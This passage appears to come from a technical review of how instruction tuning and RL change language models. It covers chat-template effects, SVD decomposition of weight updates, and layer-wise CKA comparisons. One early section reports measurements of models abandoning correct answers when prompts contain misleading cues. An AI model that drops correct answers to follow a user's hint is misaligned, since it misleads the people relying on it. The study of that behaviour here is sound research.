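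Gupta and colleagues filled all four cells for six models. Their reading was the share of correct answers that a model abandoned when the prompt contained a misleading cue. For each format, they used only questions that both the base and the tuned model had answered correctly without the cue. The results for four of the models were:

| Model | Base, plain | Tuned, plain | Base, chat | Tuned, chat |
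|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.1% | 58.4% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.5% | 25.1% | 2.0% | 37.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.1% | 43.0% | 19.4% | 77.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50.8% | 19.3% | 45.9% | 14.5% |

Llama-3.1-8B is one of the models in which the apparent effect of tuning reverses in plain text. Its base version answered few questions correctly in chat format, so the 0% is based on only 40 questions, compared with 173 in plain text. The two formats therefore cover different questions, and comparisons between them are only approximate.

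Unlike the base versions of models such as Llama, the base version of Qwen-2.5-7B could answer many questions in chat format, which left 207 for the comparison. Tuning lowered Qwen's cue-following by about 31 percentage points in both formats, so there was almost no interaction between tuning and format. This suggests that much of the interaction in the other models arises because their base versions can't use the chat template.

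Experiments with Llama-3.1-8B support that explanation. On one set of questions, the base model answered 3% correctly in chat format without a cue. When Gupta and colleagues copied the first 12 of the SFT checkpoint's 32 layers into it, accuracy rose to 72%, close to the SFT checkpoint's 74%. On prompts with a cue, the model chose the wrong option 90% of the time, up from 21%. Copying only the MLPs of the first two layers raised accuracy without a cue to 22%. The changes that let the model work in chat format therefore lie mostly in its early layers, and once they were in place, the base model's later layers followed cues too.

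A small amount of training produced the same behaviour. Gupta and colleagues tuned the base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a misleading cue. In chat format, the tuned versions chose the cued option on 86% to 94% of prompts, compared with 80% for the SFT checkpoint, which was trained on 939,000 examples. Without a cue, they answered 48% to 54% of questions correctly, against 73% for the SFT checkpoint, so they hadn't matched it in general.

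A longer prompt can have part of this effect without any training. On a broader set of questions, placing eight ordinary dialogue turns before each question raised the base model's accuracy in chat format from 3% to 25%. The cue then raised the probability of the cued option by an average of 0.14, up from 0.06. When the same eight texts appeared as questions and answers without chat roles, accuracy reached 14%, but the cue's effect was only 0.04. The chat roles therefore contributed to both increases.

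Plain-text prompts also cause measurement problems. Gupta and colleagues counted the option letter with the highest probability at the last token of the prompt as a model's answer. For the tuned models they checked in chat format, this letter matched the model's written answer on 94% to 100% of prompts. For base models in plain text, it matched on only 56% to 93%, partly because Gemma-2-2B often began its answer with a line break. Scoring the written answers instead did not change the direction of any plain-text result, but the increase for OLMo-2-7B was no longer statistically significant.

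### Web text and instructions

The content of the prompts matters as well as their format. In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B on two kinds of text. For each text, they found the ten others with the most similar last-token activations in each model, then counted how many of those ten the two models shared. They used 2,048 web texts, so two unrelated layers would share about 0.5% of these neighbours by chance.

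On web text, the two versions were similar at corresponding layers throughout the network. On prompts from IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, similarity was much lower in the later layers. A researcher who used only web text would have concluded that tuning had hardly changed the model.

One likely reason is that late layers mainly prepare the next token. Both models should continue a partial news article, but when given an instruction, the tuned model starts to answer while the base model may add another sentence to the instruction. If so, the late layers diverge because the two models are about to produce different text, which can happen even without a new representation of the instruction.

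The result also comes from a single pair of models. Wolfram and Schein found that some other kinds of input also change the pattern of similarity between models, so instruction prompts might lower the score even for two models that differ in some way other than tuning. Comparing two separately trained base models on the same instructions would show how much of the drop is specific to tuning.

### Switching the template on and off

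In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) studied how the chat template affects what models say about themselves. The experiment gave eight pairs of base and tuned models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, ten prompts that invited self-description and collected ten responses to each prompt. Another language model judged whether each response contained a disclaimer, such as "I'm just a language model", or a claim of experience, such as "I feel".

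| Share of responses with | Base, plain | Tuned, plain | Tuned, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disclaimer | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| A claim of experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

The usual comparison, between base models in plain text and tuned models in their chat template, gives a gap of 41 percentage points for disclaimers. When both get plain text, so that only the weights differ, the gap is 24 points. Giving the tuned models their template adds the other 17. Maczan did not run the base models in chat format, so we can't tell how much of the 17 points comes from the format alone and how much from its interaction with the tuned weights.

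Comparing the base model on plain text with the tuned model in chat format can also hide large effects that nearly cancel out. Tuning raised the rate of claims of experience from 5.5% to 15% in plain text, and the chat template then lowered it to 1%. The comparison shows only the small fall from 5.5% to 1%.

Maczan also averaged the activations from a middle layer in each condition and drew a line from the base model's average to the tuned model's average in chat format. The tuned model without a template fell between the two in all eight pairs, on average 38% of the way along. The line reflects everything that differs between the two conditions, including the content of the responses, so Maczan treats this result only as supporting evidence.

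A causal test gave clearer results and showed that, for disclaimers at least, one added vector can largely reproduce the template's effect. In three of the tuned models, Maczan computed a direction from the difference between activations with and without disclaimers, and added it at a middle layer while the model wrote without a template. The disclaimer rate rose from 33% to 53% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 52% with the template. It rose from 52% to 75% in Gemma-2-9B, the same as with the template, and from 28% to 50% in Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with 40% with the template. A random vector of the same length had little effect in Llama and Gemma but lowered the rate in Qwen by 25 points, so the Qwen result is harder to interpret.

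### Whether to use plain text or the template

Some researchers think a fair comparison gives every model the same plain text. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) take this view in *LLM DNA*, based on an experiment with model outputs. They collected responses from 305 models to the same 600 prompts, converted the responses to vectors with a separate embedding model, and trained a classifier to predict from the vectors whether two models were related. Leaving out the chat template for tuned models raised accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points with each of three embedding models.

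This is weak evidence for plain text. The test set was a fifth of the 166 model pairs, or about 33, so each pair changes accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 5 points. The task itself is also a problem, because related models are easier to identify when a tuned model resembles its base model. A format that conceals the effects of tuning could therefore raise accuracy, which helps with tracing ancestry but makes it harder to study what tuning changed.

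A stronger argument for plain text is that both models can process it, so the comparison varies only their weights. But tuning may have created a state that appears mainly when the chat template is used, like the interaction of 0.8 in the invented example. Plain text is also unusual input for a tuned model. The 15% rate of experiential claims that Maczan found is a real property of the tuned weights, but people using a normal chat interface would rarely see it.

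Models can also perform below their full ability when prompted with the chat template. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), applying it to otherwise identical prompts lowered accuracy on mathematics problems in all six models tested.

One compromise is a simple layout that both models can follow. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* put the labels "User:" and "Assistant:" before each message for both versions of Gemma-2-2B, because the official template "often breaks the base model". But this may miss features of the tuned model that respond to the template's special tokens.

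The right format depends on the claim. If a representation from the base model also appears in the tuned model when both are given the same plain text, that is good evidence that tuning preserved it. But plain text can't show that tuning added nothing, since an addition might appear only in the chat template. To show that tuning created something, a researcher needs to test both models in both formats, with a base model that can work in chat format. If it can't, she could first tune it on a few hundred ordinary chat examples, as Gupta and colleagues did, and add the result to the comparison. That brief tuning might already have produced some of what she is looking for. Still, anything this version shares with the fully tuned model needed only brief training to appear, so it would be poor evidence that the rest of post-training built it.

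## What happens to the weight matrices

The measurements described so far depend on which texts a researcher runs through the models and how those texts are formatted. The weights are the same for every prompt, so comparing them directly avoids this dependence. Most of a transformer's weights are in seven large matrices per layer, four in the attention heads and three in the MLP. Each matrix multiplies an incoming vector to produce an outgoing one.

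### A matrix as a list of routes

Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites a matrix as a list of routes. Each route has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ, called a singular value. To process an incoming vector, the matrix takes its dot product with v, multiplies the result by σ, and adds that much of u to the output. In symbols,

$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}=U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

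where U and V hold the output and input directions as columns and Σ holds the strengths, strongest first. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions.

For example, this matrix turns three numbers into two:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

One route carries the first input coordinate to the first output coordinate with strength 3. Another carries the second input coordinate to the second output coordinate with strength 1. The input (1, 1, 1) therefore becomes (3, 1). No route starts from the third input coordinate, so it doesn't affect the output.

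### Splitting an update into three parts

Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, describe what training did to a matrix in terms of the routes it had before. If W₀ is the matrix before training, with routes U₀, Σ₀ and V₀, and ΔW is the update that training added, they compute

$$P=U_0^{\top}\,\Delta W\,V_0$$

The entry in row i and column j of P is the amount that the update adds to the connection from old input direction j to old output direction i. They then split the update into

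$$\Delta W_{\text{diag}}=U_0\,\mathrm{diag}(P)\,V_0^{\top},\qquad \Delta W_{\text{off}}=U_0\,\big(P-\mathrm{diag}(P)\big)\,V_0^{\top},\qquad \Delta W_{\text{null}}=\Delta W-U_0PV_0^{\top}$$

The diagonal part changes the strengths of existing routes, which Qi and colleagues call reshaping. The off-diagonal part connects old input directions to different old output directions (rotation). The null part involves directions that no route of the old matrix used (routing). Because the three parts are perpendicular, their squared sizes, meaning the sums of their squared entries, add up to the squared size of the whole update:

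$$\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F^2=\lVert\Delta W_{\text{diag}}\rVert_F^2+\lVert\Delta W_{\text{off}}\rVert_F^2+\lVert\Delta W_{\text{null}}\rVert_F^2$$

Suppose that training adds this update to the matrix above:

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.2&0.3\\0&-0.1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The old routes lie along the coordinates, so P is the first two columns. Its diagonal entries raise one strength from 3 to 3.1 and lower the other from 1 to 0.9, and their squares add up to 0.02. The entry 0.2, whose square is 0.04, sends some of the second input coordinate to the first output coordinate. The entry 0.3, whose square is 0.09, connects the third input coordinate, which had no effect on the old matrix's output. The four squares add up to 0.15.

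The null part makes up 60% of that total, but such shares depend heavily on a matrix's shape. A square matrix normally has no null part, because its routes cover every direction. In OLMo-2-7B, four of the seven matrices in each layer are square, and the other three measure 4,096 by 11,008. An update of random numbers would have a null share of about 63% in those three, or 27% averaged over all seven. Qi and colleagues measured 26.5% after SFT and 26.4% after DPO, and they also conclude that the division between the off-diagonal and null parts mostly reflects shape. A random update would also have a tiny diagonal part, because only 4,096 of the 16.8 million entries in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix lie on the diagonal.

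### Removing the changed strengths

Qi and colleagues studied 12 training chains, each a base model and the checkpoints trained from it. The models had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the training methods included SFT, DPO and several kinds of reinforcement learning. In every case, the singular values before and after training had a cosine similarity above 0.9999.

A high cosine similarity between singular values is weaker evidence of stability than it sounds, because singular values are never negative, a few large ones dominate the cosine, and multiplying them all by the same factor doesn't change it. A matrix can also change completely while its singular values stay the same. If training swapped the two output directions in the example, the singular values would still be 3 and 1, but each input direction would map to the other's output direction. The number of dominant routes changed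 by at most about 3%. This number is computed from the weights and is separate from the effective rank of activations.

Their causal test is more informative. They rebuilt each trained model from its starting checkpoint plus selected parts of the update, and scored the result on five mathematics benchmarks. In 25 of the 28 training steps they tested, the full update had raised the average score by at least one point. Leaving out the diagonal part kept the score within 4.3 points of the fully trained model's in 24 of those 25. Four of the models show how much the results vary:

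| Trained model | Before training | Full update | Diagonal only | Off-diagonal only | Null only | All but diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 31.3 | 49.2 | 6.4 | 31.3 | 18.5 | 28.9 |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | 21.2 | 60.4 | 14.0 | 9.5 | 9.7 | 56.1 |
| MiMo-7B-SFT | 9.6 | 65.6 | 0.0 | 57.6 | 44.7 | 66.8 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 9.6 | 49.7 | 10.5 | 36.8 | 39.9 | 47.3 |

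The exception is the DeepSeek model, a 1.5-billion-parameter model tuned on the outputs of one with 671 billion. Without the diagonal part, it lost 20.3 points and scored below its base model. It wrote "Wait" 172 times per answer on average, up from 46, and often changed direction repeatedly without giving a final answer. In Klear-Reasoner, the off-diagonal and null parts are each worse than no update when used alone, but together they keep most of the gain, so it would be a mistake to assign a separate function to each.

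A drop of at most 4.3 points can also be a large share of a small gain. Reinforcement learning had raised Eurus-2-7B-PRIME-Zero's score from 35.8 to 42.1, but without the diagonal part it scored 38.6. It lost more than half the gain, although differences of a few points may be noise on these benchmarks.

Removing the diagonal part might do little harm simply because it is so small, so Qi and colleagues tried removing a random component of the same size for comparison. They focused on the two SFT updates with large diagonal parts, which made up 20% of the update's squared size in the DeepSeek model and 15% in Klear-Reasoner. Removing the diagonal part lowered Klear-Reasoner's score by 4.3 points, while removing a random component lowered it by 15.2. In the DeepSeek model, removing the diagonal part did more harm, lowering the score by 20.3 points compared with 5.0 for the random component.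 In the other cases, both removals had effects within the noise. The 24 cases therefore show that models rarely need the diagonal part to keep their gains, but only the Klear-Reasoner result shows that it matters less than other changes of the same size.

### Restoring the old singular values

*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2025) reports a test of the same DeepSeek model that seems to contradict this exception. Replacing the model's singular values with the base model's, multiplied by a common factor, raised its GSM8K score from 62.9% to 69.5%. Using singular values from a different pretrained model reduced the score to zero.

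Several differences could explain the contrast. He and Cao kept an overall scaling factor, which removing the diagonal part would eliminate. They also limited answers to 1,024 tokens, which favours a model that reasons more briefly. And removing the diagonal part doesn't restore the old singular values. Rotating the outputs of the example matrix, without its third column, by 30 degrees leaves the strengths at 3 and 1 but puts −0.40 and −0.13 on P's diagonal, because the outputs no longer point fully along the old directions. Deleting those two entries is meant to undo changes in strength, but it would make both routes 12% stronger, with strengths of 3.35 and 1.12.

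He and Cao also found that training rotates a matrix's input and output directions in nearly the same way. When they undid the rotation on one side of the attention matrices, accuracy fell to 0% on all four benchmarks. Replacing it with the rotation from the other side restored an instruction-tuned model's GSM8K accuracy to 84.5%, close to the original 85.1%. They conclude that the matched rotations encode what the model learned in post-training.

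Much of this has a simpler explanation. When two routes have almost equal strengths, a tiny update can rotate their directions a long way. Any small update has to rotate the input and output directions together, because otherwise the matrix would change a lot. Undoing the rotation on only one side breaks the pairing of inputs and outputs that the model learned in pretraining, so the resulting collapse doesn't show that the rotations hold anything new.

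### The size and direction of the updates

Reinforcement learning and DPO change the weights far less than the SFT that usually comes before them. Qi and colleagues give the size of each update as a fraction of the size of the weights it was added to:

| Chain | SFT | Next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.6% | 0.03% (DPO) |
| Mistral-7B | 3.8% | 0.7% (DPO) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 7.3% | 0.2% (DPO) |
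| MiMo-7B | 18.9% | 0.3% (RL) |
| Qwen3-8B (Klear-Reasoner) | 29.0% | 0.2% (RL) |

*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) reports a similar gap, with an average update size of about 0.03 for RL and 7.4 for SFT. These figures are for whole training runs, so they depend on the amount of training as well as the method.

Qi and colleagues measured the cosine between the off-diagonal parts of the SFT update and the later RL or DPO update. Its magnitude stayed below 0.008, so the two updates were nearly perpendicular. For two random updates to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the magnitude is typically about 0.0002. Compared with chance, six of the 12 cosines were significantly negative, three were weakly positive and three were indistinguishable from zero. The later stage therefore sometimes reverses a very small part of the SFT update, but it mostly changes the weights in unrelated directions.

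Updates from separate training runs on the same base model were somewhat more alike. Excluding one pair, discussed below, their cosines ranged from 0.003 to 0.146, all above chance. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* compares updates for different tasks and finds that those from RL are nearly perpendicular, while those from SFT have cosines much larger in magnitude, some negative. It argues that this is one reason RL on a new task damages a model's existing abilities less than SFT does.

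### *The Path Not Taken*

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Path Not Taken* that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) change different parts of the weight matrices. They measured the angles between the subspaces spanned by a matrix's leading singular directions before and after training. Angles of zero mean that the subspace is unchanged. They also measured the total change in the singular values, relative to their original size. In Qwen3-8B, RLVR hardly rotated the leading directions and left the singular values almost identical, while SFT rotated the directions much more and changed the singular values noticeably.

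Part of this difference follows from the size of the updates. Zhu and colleagues themselves use a theorem that limits how far the k strongest directions can rotate:

$$\sin\theta\;\le\;\frac{\lVert\Delta W\rVert_2}{\sigma_k-\sigma_{k+1}}$$

The numerator is the strength of the update's strongest route, and the denominator is the gap between the k-th strength and the next one. In the worked example, these are 0.38 and 2, so the leading direction can rotate by at most about 11 degrees. An update a hundred times smaller could rotate it by at most about a tenth of a degree, whatever the update's direction. So a small rotation after RLVR doesn't by itself show that RLVR avoids the leading directions.

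Zhu and colleagues argue that RLVR's updates are small because each step only reweights the model's own answers, which keeps the new output probabilities close to the old ones. SFT can instead pull the model towards text it would hardly ever have written. The pretrained weights then determine where RLVR's small changes go, and Zhu and colleagues predict that these changes will mostly avoid the leading directions.

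#### Which weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that RL changed only 5% to 30% of a model's weights. Training those weights alone recovered the accuracy of full training. The changed weights were spread over nearly all the matrices rather than confined to a few layers.

Zhu and colleagues used a stricter test, counting a weight as unchanged only if its stored value stayed exactly the same. They found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after RLVR, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. Much of this depends on rounding, because models usually store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that loses any change smaller than roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of the weight's value. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the unchanged weights began to change.

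A matrix's principal weights are the entries that are largest when the matrix is rebuilt from its strongest routes alone. RLVR changed these weights less often than expected by chance. But rounding hides more changes in large weights than in small ones, which could explain some of the pattern.

A training experiment is better evidence. After 320 steps of ordinary RLVR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 57.4 on four mathematics benchmarks. It averaged 53.8 when only the principal half of its weights could change, and 55.4 when only the other half could. Both restricted versions trained the same number of weights, so rounding in the final comparison can't explain the modest 1.6-point gap between them.

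Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on the leading directions. The Fisher value F of a weight measures how sensitive the probabilities of the model's own responses are to that weight. They prove that the average gradient g for a weight, which sets how hard training pushes on it, satisfies

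$$|g_i|\;\le\;\text{signal}\times\sqrt{F_i}$$

where the signal depends on the rewards or on the mismatch between the model and its training data. The bound holds for both SFT and RL, but in SFT the signal can be very large if the model would rarely have written the training responses. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Zhang and colleagues selected the 0.1% of weights with the highest Fisher values before training. RL on these alone achieved 85% of the improvement from training every weight.

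### Why the two studies disagree

*The Path Not Taken* concludes that SFT and RLVR work in distinct ways. Qi and colleagues see no clear difference in the geometry of the two methods' updates, and suggest that data and compute matter more. Some of the disagreement comes from how the two groups measure change. Both examined Klear-Reasoner. The cosine similarity between its singular values before and after SFT was 0.99993, which means that they shifted by at least 1.2% overall, not counting any common scaling. By a stricter measure that Qi and colleagues also report, the largest change to any one singular value averaged 8.6% of the matrix's largest singular value after SFT and 0.02% after the RL stage. Their own data therefore support the finding that SFT disturbed this model much more than RL did.

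The amount of training also matters. Klear-Reasoner went through heavy SFT, and results can be quite different for a lightly tuned model. SFT changed the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 0.6%, and RAFT changed the weights of the same base model by 0.5%. RAFT repeatedly tunes a model on its own best answers, and Qi and colleagues count it as RL. The largest changes to the singular values were tiny in both cases.

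The best-controlled comparison uses two models that Huan, Li and colleagues trained from Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems for *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). The SFT model imitated correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B, while the RL model learned from its own attempts. The two ended with similar scores in mathematics, but Zhu and colleagues found that 18.8% of the weights were unchanged after SFT and 68.3% after RL. The leading directions also rotated less after RL.

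Qi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from these two models. They found a cosine of 0.982 between the two updates and nearly equal sizes, and inferred that the method has almost no effect once data and compute are matched. But they appear to have measured both updates from the wrong checkpoint. They list the starting point as Qwen3-14B, whereas Huan and colleagues started from Qwen3-14B-Base. Qwen3-14B has already been through post-training, according to OpenPipe's *Qwen3 14B Instruct*. Using it as the starting point adds the same large term to both updates:

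$$W_{\text{SFT}}-W_{\text{Qwen3-14B}}=(W_{\text{SFT}}-W_{\text{Base}})+(W_{\text{Base}}-W_{\text{Qwen3-14B}})$$

The reported update sizes fit this explanation closely. They are 8.25% for RL and 8.4% for SFT, while most other RL updates that started from a base model are at most 0.5%. If the RL figure consists almost entirely of the shared term, and the real SFT update is perpendicular to that term, the cosine should equal the ratio of the two sizes, 8.25/8.4, or 0.982.

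The only other large RL update from a base model, at 8.1%, may have the same cause. Qi and colleagues measured the update relative to Qwen3-8B-Base, but Zhu and colleagues list the RL-trained model's starting point as Qwen3-8B. Neither case changes the main result about the diagonal part much. Without the two steps from the 14-billion-parameter chain, that result holds in 22 of the 23 remaining cases.

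The comparison by Huan and colleagues still doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the SFT solutions came from another model. In *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own responses and a teacher model provides feedback on every token. This feedback is as detailed as in SFT, but the updates resembled those of RL. They were small, avoided the entries associated with the strongest routes and hardly changed the singular values. The source of the training responses may therefore matter more than whether the method is SFT or RL. A direct test would compare SFT on the model's own correct answers with SFT on another model's, using the same number of steps and learning rate.

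### From weights to activations

An update's size counts every input direction equally, but a model's activations vary much more along some directions than others. In the worked example, the null part is 60% of the update, but it has no effect if the third input coordinate is always zero. If that coordinate is typically 100 while the others are near 1, the null part adds about 30 to the output, more than everything else the matrix contributes. A single matrix's weights aren't enough to tell which case applies. Qi and colleagues also caution that a direction one layer previously ignored may already have been used elsewhere in the network, so a large null part isn't evidence of a new feature.

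Weights can change substantially without affecting the output. Zhu and colleagues rotated the matrix that produces the values inside an attention head and applied a compensating rotation to the matrix that reads them. A comparison of the weights would show a large change, but the layer's output stayed exactly the same for every input. LoRA adapters also make weight comparisons harder to interpret, because they can add strong new directions, called intruder dimensions, that full tuning usually doesn't add.

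Huan and colleagues measured how far training moved the average activations of the same 14-billion-parameter models along two main axes. On mathematics problems, the shift was 8.5 after RL and 19.2 after SFT on worked reasoning, roughly in line with RL's smaller change to the weights. On tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a conversation, the shifts were 36.9 and 38.2. RL moved the average activations almost as far as SFT on these tasks, although it had left far more of the weights unchanged.

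## Whether instruction tuning makes layers more shared or more task-specific

Comparing a model's weights before and after tuning shows how much they changed, but not whether the resulting representations serve many tasks or only a few. In *Layer by Layer*, Zhao, Ziser and Cohen examined this in each layer of one model and concluded that instruction tuning makes early layers more general and middle and late layers more task-specific. Other studies have since supported parts of the claim about later layers, but the claim about early layers depends on an inference that doesn't necessarily follow from their data.

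### The three bands in *Layer by Layer*

Zhao, Ziser and Cohen tuned one copy of Llama 2 7B on a mixture of tasks, and more than 60 other copies on a single task each. The training data came from Flan 2021, a collection of more than 60 language datasets rewritten as instructions, with ten wordings for each dataset. The datasets form 12 clusters, such as translation, summarization and sentiment analysis.

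To compare two models on translation, for example, Zhao, Ziser and Cohen ran both on translation prompts, stored the last token's activation at each of the 32 layers, and computed linear CKA. A high score between the multi-task model and the translation specialist means the two arrange translation prompts in much the same way. They took this as a sign that the multi-task model holds the information the specialist learned.

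The untuned base model, used as a baseline, was very similar to the specialists in the early layers, and this similarity generally fell with depth. In later layers it stayed high for tasks such as sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection and commonsense reasoning, but was low for translation, summarization and reading comprehension. The researchers concluded that pretraining alone had encoded tasks like sentiment analysis well and tasks like translation poorly.

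The multi-task model showed a different pattern, which they divided into three bands:

| Layers | Name | Similarity to the specialists | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | Shared | Lower than the base model's for many tasks | General representations that all tasks use |
| 10–15 | Transitional | High for every task | General representations become task-specific |
| 16–32 | Refinement | Still high, though slightly less so | Further adjustment towards each task's output |

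Other measurements also showed a change at about the same depth. Zhao, Ziser and Cohen plotted the activations with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points onto a plane while trying to keep close neighbours together. At layer 1, the plots for the base and multi-task models looked alike. From layer 10 to layer 15, the multi-task model's prompts formed more distinct clusters by type of task, and the clusters grew sharper in later layers. They also counted the principal axes needed to account for 99% of the variance in each task's activations. The counts were similar for the two models in the first band, but higher for the multi-task model from the transitional layers onwards.

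In a final test, they kept seven tasks out of the mixture, including mathematics problems and judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and trained specialists on those. Up to about layer 12, the base model was slightly closer than the multi-task model to several of these specialists. In later layers, the multi-task model became as close as the base model and then closer. The scores varied too much from task to task for a transitional band to be visible.

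### Why a low score in early layers is weak evidence of sharing

The specialists trained for at most 10,000 steps and the multi-task model for up to 100,000, with early stopping in both cases. If each specialist moved one unit away from the base model, and the multi-task model moved five units in an unrelated direction, the base model would be one unit from every specialist and the multi-task model about 5.1 units from each. The multi-task model would then be less similar to the specialists than the base model is, even if its five units of movement were useless. A fairer comparison would train a few specialists for as long as the multi-task model and include a second multi-task run with a different seed to show how much of the difference is noise.

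Zhao, Ziser and Cohen also interpret low CKA scores in opposite ways at different depths. When the base model scores low against the translation specialist in late layers, they infer that it lacks information about translation. When the multi-task model scores low in early layers, they infer that its representations are more general. CKA can't distinguish between these two explanations. The base model's early layers are arguably a better candidate for a representation shared across tasks, since dozens of specialists learned their tasks with those layers almost unchanged.

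The high scores in layers 10 to 15 are more reliable, and they show that a single model can come close to matching all the specialists at once. They don't establish that different tasks use different representations, because each score covers only one task's prompts. A layer that arranged every text by topic, sentiment and grammar could match the sentiment specialist on sentiment prompts and the translation specialist on translation prompts while using the same representation for both.

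The sharper clusters are better evidence of separation between tasks than the count of axes is. Both models received the same prompts, so differences in vocabulary or length can't explain why the clusters were sharper after tuning. But the last token is also where the model prepares its answer. A translation task requires a sentence in another language and a sentiment task requires a one-word label, so the clusters in late layers may partly reflect the kind of text the model is about to produce. The count of axes measures variety within each task rather than distance between tasks, and its 99% threshold makes it sensitive to directions along which the activations hardly vary.

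Every model in the study used rank-8 LoRA, which may change layers at different depths than full fine-tuning does. *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* (2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on compressed weights in protein language models. Early layers were often similar under the two methods, while middle and late layers diverged only in some models.

The exact boundaries at layers 9 and 15 therefore shouldn't be treated as properties of instruction tuning in general. Two findings still hold for this multi-task model. From layer 10 onwards it resembles specialists on its training tasks, and its late layers also moved closer to specialists for tasks it had never trained on. Learning those particular tasks can't explain the second finding, so some of the late change must be common to many tasks, perhaps a shift from continuing a prompt to answering it.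 That makes the second finding some of the study's best evidence of sharing, even though it comes from layers described as task-specific.

### Full fine-tuning and newer models

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, from a separate group (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), compared the developers' base and SFT checkpoints for Mistral-7B and for OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The group averaged activations over all tokens, so the results don't depend on the last token alone. In OLMo2-32B, CKA between the base and SFT checkpoints stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 of 64, then fell to about 0.94 in the final layer. The average activation also shifted far more in the last five layers than in earlier ones, although activations are much larger there, which inflates any distance.

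This comparison measures distance from the base model rather than from specialists, so it doesn't contradict *Layer by Layer*. But the comparison gives no sign of a major reorganization at middle depth. The effective rank of the activations also rose and fell almost together in the base and SFT checkpoints. Effective rank gives most weight to high-variance directions, so the extra axes that Zhao, Ziser and Cohen counted may have carried very little variance.

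Zhao, Gong and colleagues also ran a causal test, swapping blocks of layers between the base and tuned checkpoints. In OLMo2-13B, replacing the first or last fifth of the base model's layers with tuned ones lowered its MMLU score by 0.001 or 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. They interpret this pattern as an inverted U, but differences this small are hard to separate from noise, and a knowledge test is poorly suited to measuring the effects of instruction tuning. Their training experiment on OLMo2-7B showed a larger effect. Training LoRA modules in one fifth of the layers, away from both ends, gave 37.5% on GSM8K, compared with 28% when they spread roughly the same number of trainable weights over all layers. This indicates where further training works best, which needn't be where the original tuning acted.

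*Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) finds a break at middle depth. It compares the tuned checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B and their base model, Llama-3.1-8B, by matching the concepts found in one checkpoint's activations with those found in another's. For most pairs of checkpoints, the match worsens from layer 14 to layer 15, and it worsens much more when one of the two is the base model. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, like Llama 2 7B, so the break falls at the end of the transitional band in *Layer by Layer*.

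However, pairs of tuned checkpoints also show a drop at this depth, though a smaller one, so the depth may be special for reasons unrelated to instruction tuning. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) provides some support for this. It uses CKA to compare a model's layers with each other and find where the representation changes abruptly, and it reports that these layers are also the most susceptible to change during fine-tuning. Tuning may therefore strengthen a transition that formed during pretraining.

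Even reliable measurements of how much each layer changes wouldn't show which layers matter for a task. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned four models of up to 7 billion parameters, each on one task at a time: sentiment classification, question answering or translation. They used edge attribution patching, which estimates how much the output depends on each connection between components. The 400 most important connections were enough to keep at least 90% of performance, and corrupting them did far more damage than corrupting 400 random ones.

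The largest changes in representation came in roughly the last tenth of the layers. The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones that had changed most. A layer can therefore be essential to the tuned behaviour even if its CKA score between the two checkpoints is high. In the chat-format experiment by Gupta and colleagues, copying the early layers from the tuned checkpoint was enough for the base model to nearly match the tuned model's accuracy.

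### Heads that represent the task

A model can do the same task from an instruction ("The antonym of push is") or from examples ("hot: cold; push:"). If both prompts produce the same internal representation of "find the opposite", that representation is shared across wordings but specific to one task.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for attention heads whose output, when converted into its top vocabulary words, describes the task. On antonym prompts, the top words for some heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct included "opposite" and "reverse". For an average task, 73% of these task-describing heads were the same whether the prompt gave instructions or examples. Related tasks shared many heads, but unrelated tasks often used different ones.

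To test whether the heads mattered, they averaged the heads' outputs over prompts that stated the task and inserted them into prompts that gave only the query word. Outputs from instructions and from examples had similar effects, recovering between 10% and 90% of performance depending on the task. Outputs from a related task did not work, even where the two tasks shared some heads. One shared head in layer 16 favours "cities" when the task is to name a capital and "companies" when it is to name a manufacturer. Counting shared heads can therefore overstate how similarly a model represents two tasks.

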